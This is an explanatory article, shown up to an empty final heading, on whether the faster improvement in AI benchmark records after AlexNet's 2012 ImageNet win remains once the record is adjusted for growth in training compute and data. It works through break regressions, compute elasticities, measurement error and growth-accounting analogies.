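# Does the 2012 deep learning break in AI benchmark records survive adjustment for compute, data and research effort?

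## What changed around 2012: the records, the inputs, or both?

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed task, such as naming the object in each of 150,000 photographs, with a fixed scoring rule. Researchers test a system on examples it was not trained on and publish the score. The best score published by a given date is the record, or state of the art, and how fast it improves is a common measure of how fast the field is progressing. On several benchmarks, the record began to improve faster after about 2012, when deep learning displaced older methods.

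In the same years, researchers also began to train their systems with far more computation and on far larger datasets, and more people joined the field. Faster improvement in the records may therefore reflect a better method, more inputs, or both.

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted average of the numbers it receives and passes a result to the next layer. Training begins with random weights. For each labelled example, the program compares its output with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The standard way to compute these shifts is backpropagation, which works from the last layer back to the first. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and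 Ronald Williams made the technique popular.

Deep learning means training networks with many layers in this way, so that later layers can combine the simple patterns that earlier layers detect. In the leading vision systems before 2012, engineers designed by hand the measurements that a program took from an image. Only the last step involved learning, when a statistical classifier used those measurements to assign the image to a category.

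### The ImageNet record

The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers labelled by hand. From 2010 its makers ran an annual contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could guess up to five categories for each test image, because each image had only one label even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matched the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists every team's results, and the winners were as follows.

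| Year | Winning entry | Kind of method | Top-5 error | Cut from previous year's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Deep neural network | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Deep neural network | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deep neural network | 6.7% | 43% |

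The winning error kept falling after that. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives it as 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest with a system they entered as SuperVision, now usually called AlexNet. Its error is reported as both 16.4% and 15.3%, and both numbers are correct. The entry trained only on the contest's own images reached 16.4%, while entries also trained on extra images from a larger ImageNet release of autumn 2011 reached 15.3%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports the lower figure as the winning result, and many later accounts repeat it. For a time series, 16.4% is the better choice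 because the other figures in the table also come from contest data alone. (Clarifai's 2013 system reached 11.2% with outside images.) The 1.1-point gap gives a rough idea of how much one method improved in one year from extra data and the computation to train on it.

The accuracy of older methods barely changed in 2012. The best entry without a deep network, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so without AlexNet the record would not have improved that year.

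### A jump or a faster rate

A break in a record series can take two forms. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which the old rate of improvement resumes. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself. A standard break test fits both at once. Let y be the record in year t, on whatever scale the analyst has chosen, and let D equal 0 before 2012 and 1 from 2012 onwards. Then

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − 2012)

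where b is the old yearly rate, c is the level shift and d is the slope change. A single invention that nobody improved on would leave mainly a level shift. A method that kept getting better would leave a slope change, and so would inputs that kept growing faster.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how many years the jump would have taken at the previous rate of progress, without adjusting for inputs. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet arrived about 3 years ahead of the trend.

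How far AlexNet was ahead of the trend depends on the scale used for error. Going from 50% error to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%, so a straight line in raw error is a doubtful model of progress. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation using the logarithm of the error, which treats equal percentage cuts as equal progress, and the reciprocal, which gives still more weight to gains near zero. AlexNet was 4 years ahead on the logarithmic scale and 6 on the reciprocal scale. These estimates and the one based on raw error all fall short of the ten-year discontinuity that AI Impacts was looking for. Using an error of 15.3% for AlexNet instead of 16.4% raises the estimates to about 3.4 years on the raw scale, 4.9 on the logarithmic scale and 7.1 on the reciprocal scale.

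The trend behind these numbers comes from a single interval, because the contest had run only twice before 2012, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error had been one point lower, the linear estimate would be about 1.5 years instead of 3. If it had been one point higher, the estimate would be more than 6. A difference of one point can depend on which teams enter and how far along their work is. The Xerox team that won in 2011 had an error of 33.6% the year before, so it improved by 7.8 points between the two contests, more than three times the improvement in the record.

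The winning error fell by 4.7 percentage points in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014, about twice the rate before AlexNet. It then fell by 3.1 points in 2015 and by only 1.3 over the next two years, since there was little error left to remove. As a share of the previous year's error, the cuts were 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014, 47% in 2015 and about 21% a year from 2015 to 2017, all much larger than the 9% cut in 2011. So on a logarithmic scale the raw series looks like a jump followed by a faster rate of progress, while on a linear scale the faster rate lasts about three years. On either scale, the rate before AlexNet is based on a single year of progress.

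### How fast the inputs grew

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a computer performs to train a model. It is the easiest input to measure, and *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimates it for AlexNet in two ways. The first multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the data, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, 2 operations per step, and 3 to cover the backward as well as the forward computation, which gives just under 5 × 10^17 operations. The second uses the running time of the two graphics processors, which was five to six days, and gives about 5 × 10^17 operations if they worked at a third of their rated speed. The two estimates agree more closely than usual. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones.

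*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected such estimates for 123 milestone systems and fitted exponential trends to them. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months between 1952 and 2010 (interval 17 to 29 months), and every 5.7 months between 2010 and 2022 (interval 4.3 to 9 months). Secondary accounts give different figures for the earlier period because the paper's abstract rounds it to 20 months and its conclusion to 18. These differences are small compared with the change in pace, from about 1.5-fold growth a year, or fiftyfold in a decade, to more than fourfold a year, or about two-million-fold in a decade.

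OpenAI had estimated an even faster pace from 2012, with training compute doubling every 3.4 months and rising 300,000-fold from AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's small sample of about 15 systems and its assumption of a single trend. From late 2015, a few large corporations trained systems with far more compute than any others of the same date, and these systems formed a separate group. Drawing a single line from AlexNet to that group overstates the growth rate.

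The fast growth has continued. In *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 2026), Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the dataset, estimates growth of fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Estimate | Systems and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| OpenAI | Headline results, 1959–2012 | about 2 years |
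| OpenAI | Headline results from 2012 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems without the largest, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The compute data provide limited evidence about what happened in 2012. Only 19 systems cover the whole period from 1952 to 2010. The date of the change in trend is also uncertain, because the later doubling time is nearly the same whether the new trend starts in 2010 (5.6 months) or 2012 (5.7 months). Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) favors 2010 because several systems before AlexNet already had the main features of deep learning. Finally, systems could enter the dataset by improving significantly on the state of the art, so it tracks record-setting systems and is a poor guide to how much compute an ordinary laboratory used.

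Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable discontinuity in compute at the transition. Compute changed slope without a level shift, whereas the ImageNet record jumped.

Compute also grew within the ImageNet series. By OpenAI's operation counts, the VGG network, a close second in 2014 with an error of 7.3%, took about 18 times as much compute as AlexNet, and the ResNet of 2015 about 22 times. But OpenAI estimates that a 2013 network by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus took only about 7% more compute than AlexNet, and their contest entry that year had an error of 13.5%, almost three points lower than AlexNet's. Teams often averaged the outputs of several networks, so figures for one network understate the compute an entry used, but the gains in the record clearly did not always match the growth in compute.

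There is no comparable trend line for data, which grew in a single jump. Before leading the ImageNet project, Fei-Fei Li built Caltech 101, a dataset of 9,000 images that became a standard benchmark. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe labelled image sets of the period as holding tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet, which came out in 2009, held about 14 million. According to Understanding AI, Li's group first calculated that selecting and labelling the pictures with student help would take more than 18 years, but the crowdsourcing service Amazon Mechanical Turk cut that to two. The smaller training set used in the ImageNet contest was still about 130 times the size of Caltech 101.

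Every team in the main contest from 2010 to 2014, including the two winners before AlexNet, had the same roughly 1.2 million training images. Growth in labelled data therefore cannot by itself explain the drop in error between 2011 and 2012. It could still explain why a large neural network was able to win by then, if networks need more examples than hand-designed systems to do well.

### Two readings of 2012

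*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the view that inputs drive the records. Sutton argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as though the amount available to them were constant, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge of the subject. This helps at first and then levels off. The large advances come later, from general methods (search and learning) that can use whatever computation has become available. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical models had been beating systems built on linguistic knowledge since the 1970s, and Sutton calls deep learning "the most recent step in this consistent direction". On this account, the 2012 break came when computation became cheap enough for an old idea to work well.

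Sutton argues from cases he picked with hindsight and does not measure how much of any gain came from computation. He also gives method a larger role than his essay's reputation suggests. Hand-built features that level off and networks that keep improving are different methods, and Sutton says that computation helped in speech recognition only once researchers had found a way to use it.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton come closer to the view that deep learning was a break in method. They attribute its rise to a series of advances in architecture and training procedures. They argue that size alone does not explain the results, because deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of adjustable weights. One of the advances, the rectified linear unit, made deep networks much easier to train. It is a neuron that outputs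 zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. LeCun had said something similar right after Krizhevsky presented the 2012 result in Florence, calling it an "unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

The same lecture also contains evidence for the other side. Bengio and colleagues name two keys to the 2012 victory, the million labelled images that Li's group had collected and Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics processors, and neither is a new learning method. They write that the winning network, AlexNet, had a few novelties but was otherwise the kind that LeCun had been developing for many years. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998.

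Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's tests of AlexNet's parts suggest how hard it is to separate compute from method. Doubling the number of feature detectors in each convolutional layer, which meant spreading the network over two processors, lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points. Normalising the neurons' outputs lowered it by the same amount, and changing how the network pooled neighbouring outputs lowered it by 0.3 points. The first change is mostly an increase in compute, and the other two are changes of method. All three gains are small compared with AlexNet's lead of about ten points over the runner-up. The rectified linear units are harder to classify. They are an improvement in method, but they helped in the way extra compute would, by making deep networks train several times faster. Without them, the team could not have experimented with networks of that size.

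Hinton (2012), in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, gave three reasons why neural networks had disappointed for so long: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers had started deep networks from badly chosen initial weights, usually too small, so that the training signal died out on its way back through the layers. The first two reasons concern inputs and the third concerns method. He called the obstacle "a practical limitation not a theoretical one".

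A later and more widely repeated version of Hinton's list has four items, two about inputs and two about methods. Datasets were thousands of times too small, and computers were millions of times too slow. The initial weights were bad, and Hinton adds that researchers used the wrong type of non-linearity (the function each neuron applies to its input). The shortfall in computing speed is a thousand times larger than in the earlier version, so the multipliers are best read as figures of speech. The list also doesn't include estimates of how much each item mattered, so it can't be used to work out how well a 1995 network would have done with good initial weights and 1995 computers, or with bad initial weights and 2012 computers.

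The two readings are partly compatible. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the result an "overdue paradigm shift" and also say that neural networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". The two statements are linked by the claim that methods that depend on hand-engineering gain less from additional data and computation than a general learning procedure does. If that is right, the new method mattered because it could make better use of data and computation, which also made increases in both matter more.

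### Why the raw record cannot separate them

A simple model makes the difficulty precise. Suppose that progress on a benchmark, on some suitable scale, has two sources. Each doubling of training compute adds an amount e, and better methods add an amount m every year. If compute doubles g times a year, the record improves each year by

e·g + m

The doubling times of Sevilla and colleagues imply that g was about 0.56 before the bend and 2.1 after it. The slope change in the record is then

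d ≈ 1.54·e + (m after − m before)

A break test on the raw record estimates d, the size of the break. But d depends on two unknowns, the value of a doubling and the change in the pace of methods, and the test alone can't separate them.

A record might improve by 1 unit a year before the break and by 3 units a year after it. If each doubling of compute adds 1.3 units, the faster growth of compute explains the whole increase, and methods contribute a steady 0.27 units a year throughout. If compute adds nothing, the contribution of methods tripled. If a doubling adds 0.65 units, compute and methods each explain half of the increase. All three explanations produce the same series, so more years of data would make the estimate of d more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Even a very strong statistical result would establish only that the rate changed, not why.

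The level shift is no easier to interpret. A jump can come from a new design or from one team training a much larger model than its rivals. Both apply to AlexNet, which had several new features and was, according to its paper, one of the largest convolutional networks trained up to that time. Adding more benchmarks to the test does not help much either, because compute, datasets and research effort grew across the field as deep learning spread. To separate the effect of new methods from that of larger inputs, an analyst needs either an estimate of e from a source other than the bend itself or a comparison in which old and new methods receive the same inputs.

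## How is a benchmark record adjusted for compute and data before testing for a break?

Adjusting a benchmark record for inputs means subtracting the improvement that growth in compute and data would predict, then testing whether a break remains. The regression is a small extension of the break test on the raw record. The difficult part is estimating how much an increase in compute improves benchmark results, because plausible estimates can lead to opposite conclusions from the same series.

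### Putting the record in log odds

Because gains in percentage points shrink as a record nears 100%, a break test on raw percentages could find a slowdown that comes only from the scale. Analysts avoid this by converting the share of correct answers, p, into log odds:

y = ln(p / (1 − p))

A system that gets half its answers right has log odds of 0. The log odds are 2.2 at 90% accuracy and 4.6 at 99%, and they have no upper limit. Halving a low error rate adds about 0.7, however low it already is, just as on a logarithmic scale of error.

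The raw ImageNet record still speeds up in 2012 after conversion to log odds. The winning score rose by 0.12 from 2010 to 2011 and by 0.57 from 2011 to 2012, when AlexNet won. The next three yearly gains were 0.39, 0.61 and 0.66, and the average yearly gain from 2015 to 2017 was 0.24.

### Adding compute and data to the break test

Let C be the training compute of the system that held the record in year t, and N the number of examples in its training set. The adjusted test is

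y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − 2012) + e·log₁₀C + f·log₁₀N + u

As in the raw test, D is 0 before 2012 and 1 from 2012 onwards. The error term u covers everything else that affects the record in a given year, such as which teams entered. The constant a only sets the starting level.

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Yearly gain before 2012, with compute and data held constant |
| c | Jump in 2012 beyond what compute and data predict |
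| d | Change in the yearly gain from 2012, with compute and data held constant |
| e | Gain from ten times more compute, at the same date and with the same data |
| f | Gain from ten times more data, at the same date and with the same compute |

The coefficient e is the compute elasticity, now measured per tenfold increase in compute (about 3.3 doublings) instead of per doubling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with other inputs fixed. Since y is the logarithm of the odds, e fits that definition apart from its units. For example, an e of 0.355 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.43, or that 1% more compute raises them by about 0.15%.

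The data coefficient, f, is easy to misread because training compute depends on the amount of data. Training the same network on ten times as many examples, with the same number of passes, also takes ten times as much compute, so the predicted gain is e + f. The coefficient f alone applies to the less common case where the number of examples grows but compute stays fixed, because the team uses a smaller model or fewer passes.

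The usual null hypothesis is that c and d are both zero, meaning that a single straight line describes the record before and after 2012 once compute and data are accounted for. An F-test compares how well the regression fits with and without these two break terms. An analyst interested only in a lasting change of pace can test d alone. If the test rejects the null, something other than measured compute and data changed around 2012. That could be a better method or an influx of researchers, which this regression leaves out.

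The test also assumes that the analyst chose 2012 without looking at the record. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated AI progress with no acceleration, let a program pick the most likely break date, and counted an acceleration whenever the slope after that date was sufficiently steeper than the slope before. The program falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Testing 2012 is less likely to produce a false break than searching for a date, since AlexNet is a known event. But the choice is not fully independent of the record, because AlexNet is famous partly for the size of its jump.

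### Why the break terms need adjusting too

The regression gives the same c and d as a longer procedure that shows more clearly what the adjustment does:

1. Regress the record on a constant, the time trend, log compute and log data, and keep the residuals.
2. Regress each of the two break terms on the same variables, and keep those residuals as well.
3. Regress the residuals of the record on the residuals of the break terms.

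Econometricians call this equivalence the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, and the proof is short. Write the fitted regression as y = Bβ + Xγ + û, where B holds the two break terms, X holds the constant, the trend and the inputs, and û is the final residual. Let M stand for the operation of taking residuals from a regression on X. Applying M to X leaves nothing, and applying it to û changes nothing, because û is already uncorrelated with X. So

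My = (MB)β + û

The residual û is also uncorrelated with MB, so β is exactly what a regression of My on MB gives.

Adjusting only the record, by regressing it on time and inputs and then testing the residuals for a break, understates the break. If compute rose faster after 2012, the first regression attributes to compute everything else that sped up at the same time, including any real improvement in methods. With a single break term, the estimate shrinks by the share of that term's variation that the trend and inputs can predict, so if they predict 90% of it, the estimate is only a tenth of the break.

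### An invented example

Suppose a record improves by 0.15 log odds a year before 2012 and by 0.45 a year afterwards. Training compute doubles every 18 months before 2012 and every 6 months afterwards, which is 0.2 and then 0.6 tenfold increases a year. These are the rounded growth rates that Sevilla and colleagues give for milestone systems before and after 2010. The training data stay the same throughout, and there is no jump in 2012.

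Compute then contributes 0.2·e a year before 2012 and 0.6·e a year after it. Subtracting these amounts leaves

residual slope before = 0.15 − 0.2·e

residual slope after = 0.45 − 0.6·e

remaining slope change d = 0.30 − 0.4·e

| Elasticity per tenfold increase in compute | Residual slope before 2012 | Residual slope after 2012 | Remaining slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
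| 0.355 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

At an elasticity of 0.75, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.1, and compute explains all the progress in both periods. At 0.355, the multiplier is 1.43 and slightly more than half of the break remains. The value of 0.355 comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), a study of ImageNet models. An elasticity of 1 is hard to believe because it implies that methods were getting worse, and did so faster after 2012. If methods never get worse, the elasticity in this example cannot be above 0.75, but the record doesn't narrow it further.

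The result also depends on whether the analyst measures the break as the difference between the slopes before and after it or as their ratio. Since the record's slope and the growth of compute both tripled, the residual slope also triples for any elasticity below 0.75. With an elasticity of 0.355, adjustment therefore removes almost half of the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged. The regression tests the difference, but the ratio is the relevant measure for an analyst who wants to know whether methods began to improve three times as fast.

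### Where the elasticity comes from

One option is to estimate e in the regression along with the other coefficients. This is impossible in the invented example because log compute follows two straight lines that meet in 2012, and the trend and slope terms can reproduce that path exactly. Every row of the table therefore fits the record equally well.

Real compute series are less regular, and the estimate of e depends entirely on their irregularities. The trend and break terms fit a separate straight line to each period, which absorbs all the steady growth in compute. This leaves only how much more or less compute each record-setting system used than was normal for its date. The regression gives a large e if the record was ahead of its trend when compute was ahead of its own, and an e close to zero if the two departures are unrelated.

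An advantage of this approach is that the elasticity e comes from the same benchmark, scale and systems as the record. But method and compute can be related even in the irregularities. A strong team may have both an unusually large computer and an unusually good design. In that case, e includes part of the design's value, and the adjustment removes too much.

The alternative is to take the elasticity, e, from experiments in which researchers train one design at several sizes, change nothing else, and measure how performance rises with compute. Scaling laws are curves fitted to such experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that they provide this kind of elasticity directly. The analyst then subtracts e·log₁₀C from the record and runs the ordinary break test on the remainder. The break terms need no adjustment, because e is fixed and cannot absorb part of the break.

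More compute and better algorithms usually arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and measured how capability rose with compute within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA language models. The four models in each generation shared a training recipe. They then used the slope between capability and compute to estimate how much less compute leading models needed each year to reach a given capability.

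| Models that supply the slope | Gain in capability per unit of log compute | Implied yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |

Their central estimate is a sixfold fall a year, but the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, and much of that range comes from the slope. They found no explanation for the low LLaMA 3.1 value and no strong reason to discard it. If the elasticity varies this much between successive models from one developer, applying it to a different field and decade is a considerable risk.

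An elasticity taken from another study also has to match the record it adjusts. Erdil and Besiroglu measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only a system's first guess, so their 0.355 does not apply directly to a top-5 record. In their model a shortage of data can also limit accuracy, and 0.355 is the effect of compute when data are plentiful. For records set before 2012, an elasticity estimated for deep networks may not hold for programs with hand-designed features. Using a single e also assumes that a unit of compute has the same effect throughout the series, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress in algorithms to innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

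Neither source is good enough on its own, so it is more informative to repeat the test over a range of elasticities and report the value at which the break disappears, which is 0.75 in the invented example. Readers can then compare that threshold with whatever experiments exist. For instance, the interval around Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is about 0.17 to 0.53 per tenfold increase. Some of the break in the invented example remains throughout that interval, falling from 0.23 log odds a year at the low end to 0.09 at the high end.

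### Why short series give uncertain answers

Compute, data and the post-2012 terms all rise together, a problem known as collinearity. The usual formula for the variance of an estimated coefficient shows the cost:

variance of e = σ² / [S·(1 − R²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the error term, S is the total variation in log compute, and R² is the share of that variation that the other terms in the regression can predict. If they predict 95% of it, the variance of the estimated compute coefficient is 20 times as large as it would be if compute moved independently of them, and the standard error is about 4.5 times as large. In the invented example, R² is 1, so the variance is infinite.

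In the ImageNet contest, the training set barely changed, so the data term cannot be distinguished from the constant and drops out. That leaves five coefficients to estimate from only eight annual records. Only two of those records are from before 2012, and a straight line fits any two points exactly, whatever the value of the elasticity e. The elasticity is therefore estimated entirely from how the six later records scatter around their own line.

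Uncertainty about e makes the adjusted break uncertain too. Suppose an analyst runs the regression on a series like the invented one, but in which compute is irregular enough to estimate e, and finds e = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.25. The remaining slope change is 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.08. Its standard error is at least 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.28. The remaining break is not statistically significant, but the interval includes both zero and a break almost as large as the 0.30 in the raw record, so the test hardly narrows the possibilities. A non-significant result after adjustment would be evidence against a break only if the interval excluded every break large enough to matter.

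Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a model that accounts for the size of each system and its training data, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They let the pace of algorithmic progress differ before and after a cutoff year, and repeated this for cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. The estimated pace was faster after the cutoff every time, but while the difference was pronounced for 2017, it was usually marginal for the other years. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They did not conclude that the pace had been constant, because the test was "statistically under-powered" even with far more observations than an annual record can supply.

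The study also shows a partial remedy, which is to use many models from each year instead of only the record-holder. Models published at the same time differ in compute, so comparing them helps estimate e without relying on the trend. However, models from the same paper share most of their design and are not independent observations, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues kept at most three from each paper. Developers who can afford the largest models may also have the best methods, which would again inflate the estimate of e.

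Even with a larger sample of 124 image-recognition models, Erdil and Besiroglu could not estimate the effect of data reliably. When they repeatedly resampled their dataset and refitted the model, about 5% of the samples gave unrealistic values. They solved this with priors, which are assumptions about likely values that the estimation combines with the data. Their priors were centred on zero, which pulled the estimates towards no effect. An analyst could instead centre the prior for e on an experimental value, which would combine the two sources of the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu would also have preferred to estimate algorithmic quality separately for each year, but the results were too noisy. They therefore assumed a constant pace and warned readers not to take it as a finding.

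### How errors in compute affect the break

Papers often do not report training compute, so analysts have to reconstruct it by one of the two methods that OpenAI used for AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a general formula for each. The first counts operations:

compute = 3 × operations in a forward pass × training examples × passes through the data

A forward pass turns one input into an output, and takes roughly two operations for each connection in the network. As in the AlexNet estimate, the factor of 3 allows for the backward pass as well. The second formula uses the hardware:

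compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the processors actually reach. Both formulas often require guesses.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the training compute of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that trained for about 2,500 processor-days. OpenAI did not state the precision of the arithmetic, so Epoch AI assumed the faster 16-bit format, with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of 30%. This gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. In Epoch AI's own experiments on single processors, utilisation varied from 30% to 75%, so the utilisation assumption alone could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 2.5. For another model, MedBERT, uncertainty about precision changes the estimate by a factor of four.

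Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how certain they are. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 in either direction for the best grade, 10 for the middle one and 31 for the most speculative. Each grade covers the model's compute, size and dataset, and reflects the least certain of the three.

An error that makes every estimate too high by the same factor changes only the constant a, but an error that begins in 2012 changes the level shift c. For example, some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while others count two. An analyst who mixed these conventions, and so doubled measured compute from 2012 onwards, would subtract too much from the later records. With an elasticity of 0.355, this would lower c by about 0.11 log odds.

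Random errors bias the elasticity towards zero if the regression estimates it. Let V be the variance of true compute around its trend and W the variance of the measurement errors, both on a log scale. In a large sample the regression gives

estimated e = true e × V / (V + W)

The trend and break terms absorb the decade of growth in compute, so what matters is how large the errors are relative to the irregularities around that growth, even though they look small beside the growth itself.

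Suppose the true elasticity in the invented example is 0.75, so that there is no real break, and the compute of record-setting systems typically differs from its trend by a factor of 2 (a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log₁₀ scale). If the compute estimates had errors the size of Epoch AI's best grade, the regression would give an elasticity of about 0.39 and a false slope change of 0.14. With errors of the middle grade, it would give an elasticity of 0.15 and a false slope change of 0.24. Measurement error therefore makes the estimated break too large whenever compute growth sped up, whereas collinearity makes the estimate uncertain.

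Some methods of filling in missing compute figures create new problems. When a paper does not name its processor, Epoch AI recommends using the average speed of the processors in that year's papers. This is reasonable for estimating a trend, but it removes the system's own departure from the trend, which the regression needs. For some recent models with few published details, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It tells users to exclude these estimates from any study of how benchmarks depend on compute, since the reasoning would be circular.

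Epoch AI's operation count assumes a network trained by backpropagation, but the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features instead. Compute is therefore hardest to estimate for the years before the break, which also have the fewest observations.

An imported elasticity avoids the bias towards zero because errors in the compute series cannot change it, but the adjustment still depends on the measured growth rate of compute. OpenAI estimated that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012, or 1.06 tenfold increases a year, while Sevilla and colleagues estimated 0.6. In the invented example, with an elasticity of 0.355, OpenAI's rate leaves a residual slope of 0.07 after 2012, compared with 0.08 before, so the break disappears. Sevilla and colleagues' rate leaves a slope of 0.24, three times the slope before 2012.

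### The Solow residual

Economists have been making the same kind of subtraction since the 1950s. In the growth accounting associated with Robert Solow, an economy's output grows partly because it uses more capital and labour. The growth left over is the Solow residual:

g_A = g_Y − α·g_K − (1 − α)·g_L

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. Many economists treat the residual g_A, also called total factor productivity growth, as a measure of technical progress. The benchmark record corresponds to output, training compute to capital, and e to α. Testing the adjusted record for a break is like testing for faster productivity growth.

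Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, objected to the usual interpretation of the residual as technical progress. They argued that this label does not explain the residual, which also includes any error in measuring inputs. They proposed that almost no residual would remain if economists measured output and inputs accurately. For the postwar United States, they found that growth in labour and capital accounted for nearly all the growth in output. Later research mostly concluded that measurement errors explain only part of the residual.

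Several of Jorgenson and Griliches's concerns also apply to training compute. Economists often assumed that the services machines provide are proportional to the stock of machines, although a machine may stand idle for part of the day. Estimates of compute from hardware time need a utilisation rate for the same reason. Jorgenson and Griliches also warned against adding unlike inputs incorrectly, and Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Training compute covers the final version of a model and leaves out trial runs, which may be the largest omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the share spent on experiments rose after 2012, the standard measure understates the growth of inputs and overstates the residual.

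Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, apply growth accounting directly to AI and face the measurement problem that Jorgenson and Griliches described. Standard theory implies that an input's elasticity equals its share of costs if firms minimise costs. Douglas and Verstyuk therefore take the elasticity α from industry accounts, which give about 0.20 for research and development organisations. This is another way to get an elasticity from an outside source instead of estimating it, and they chose it partly because a few decades of annual data are too few to estimate many parameters.

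Douglas and Verstyuk measure capital by the computing power of all the computers in the United States, which doubles about every two years. With α, the exponent on capital, at 0.20, growth at that pace doubles output every ten years. AI papers and patents grow at about that rate over the long run, but the index they built from thousands of benchmarks doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, so a large residual appears to remain.

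But the measure of capital assumes that AI research uses a constant share of all computing. Douglas and Verstyuk doubt this, because the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI processors, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's computing power instead doubled every six months, as training compute did in Sevilla and colleagues' data, capital alone would double output every 2.5 years. The benchmark index grew at about that pace, so faster progress in methods would not be needed to explain it.

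Better measurement shrinks the residual if the earlier figures understated the growth of inputs, but enlarges it if they overstated that growth. In the invented example, replacing OpenAI's growth rate with the one that Sevilla and colleagues estimated from a larger sample triples the residual after 2012.

Growth accounting subtracts labour as well as capital, and Douglas and Verstyuk's α of 0.20 gives labour a weight of 0.80. The benchmark regression has terms for compute and data but none for researchers, so any gain from having more of them counts as better methods.

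## How should researchers and submissions be counted?

The adjusted break test leaves out research effort, which is harder to add than compute because it raises a record in two ways. More submissions to a benchmark raise its best score through chance and tuning, even if nobody has a better idea. More people working on the problem, or working on it for longer, also produce more ideas.

### The best of many attempts

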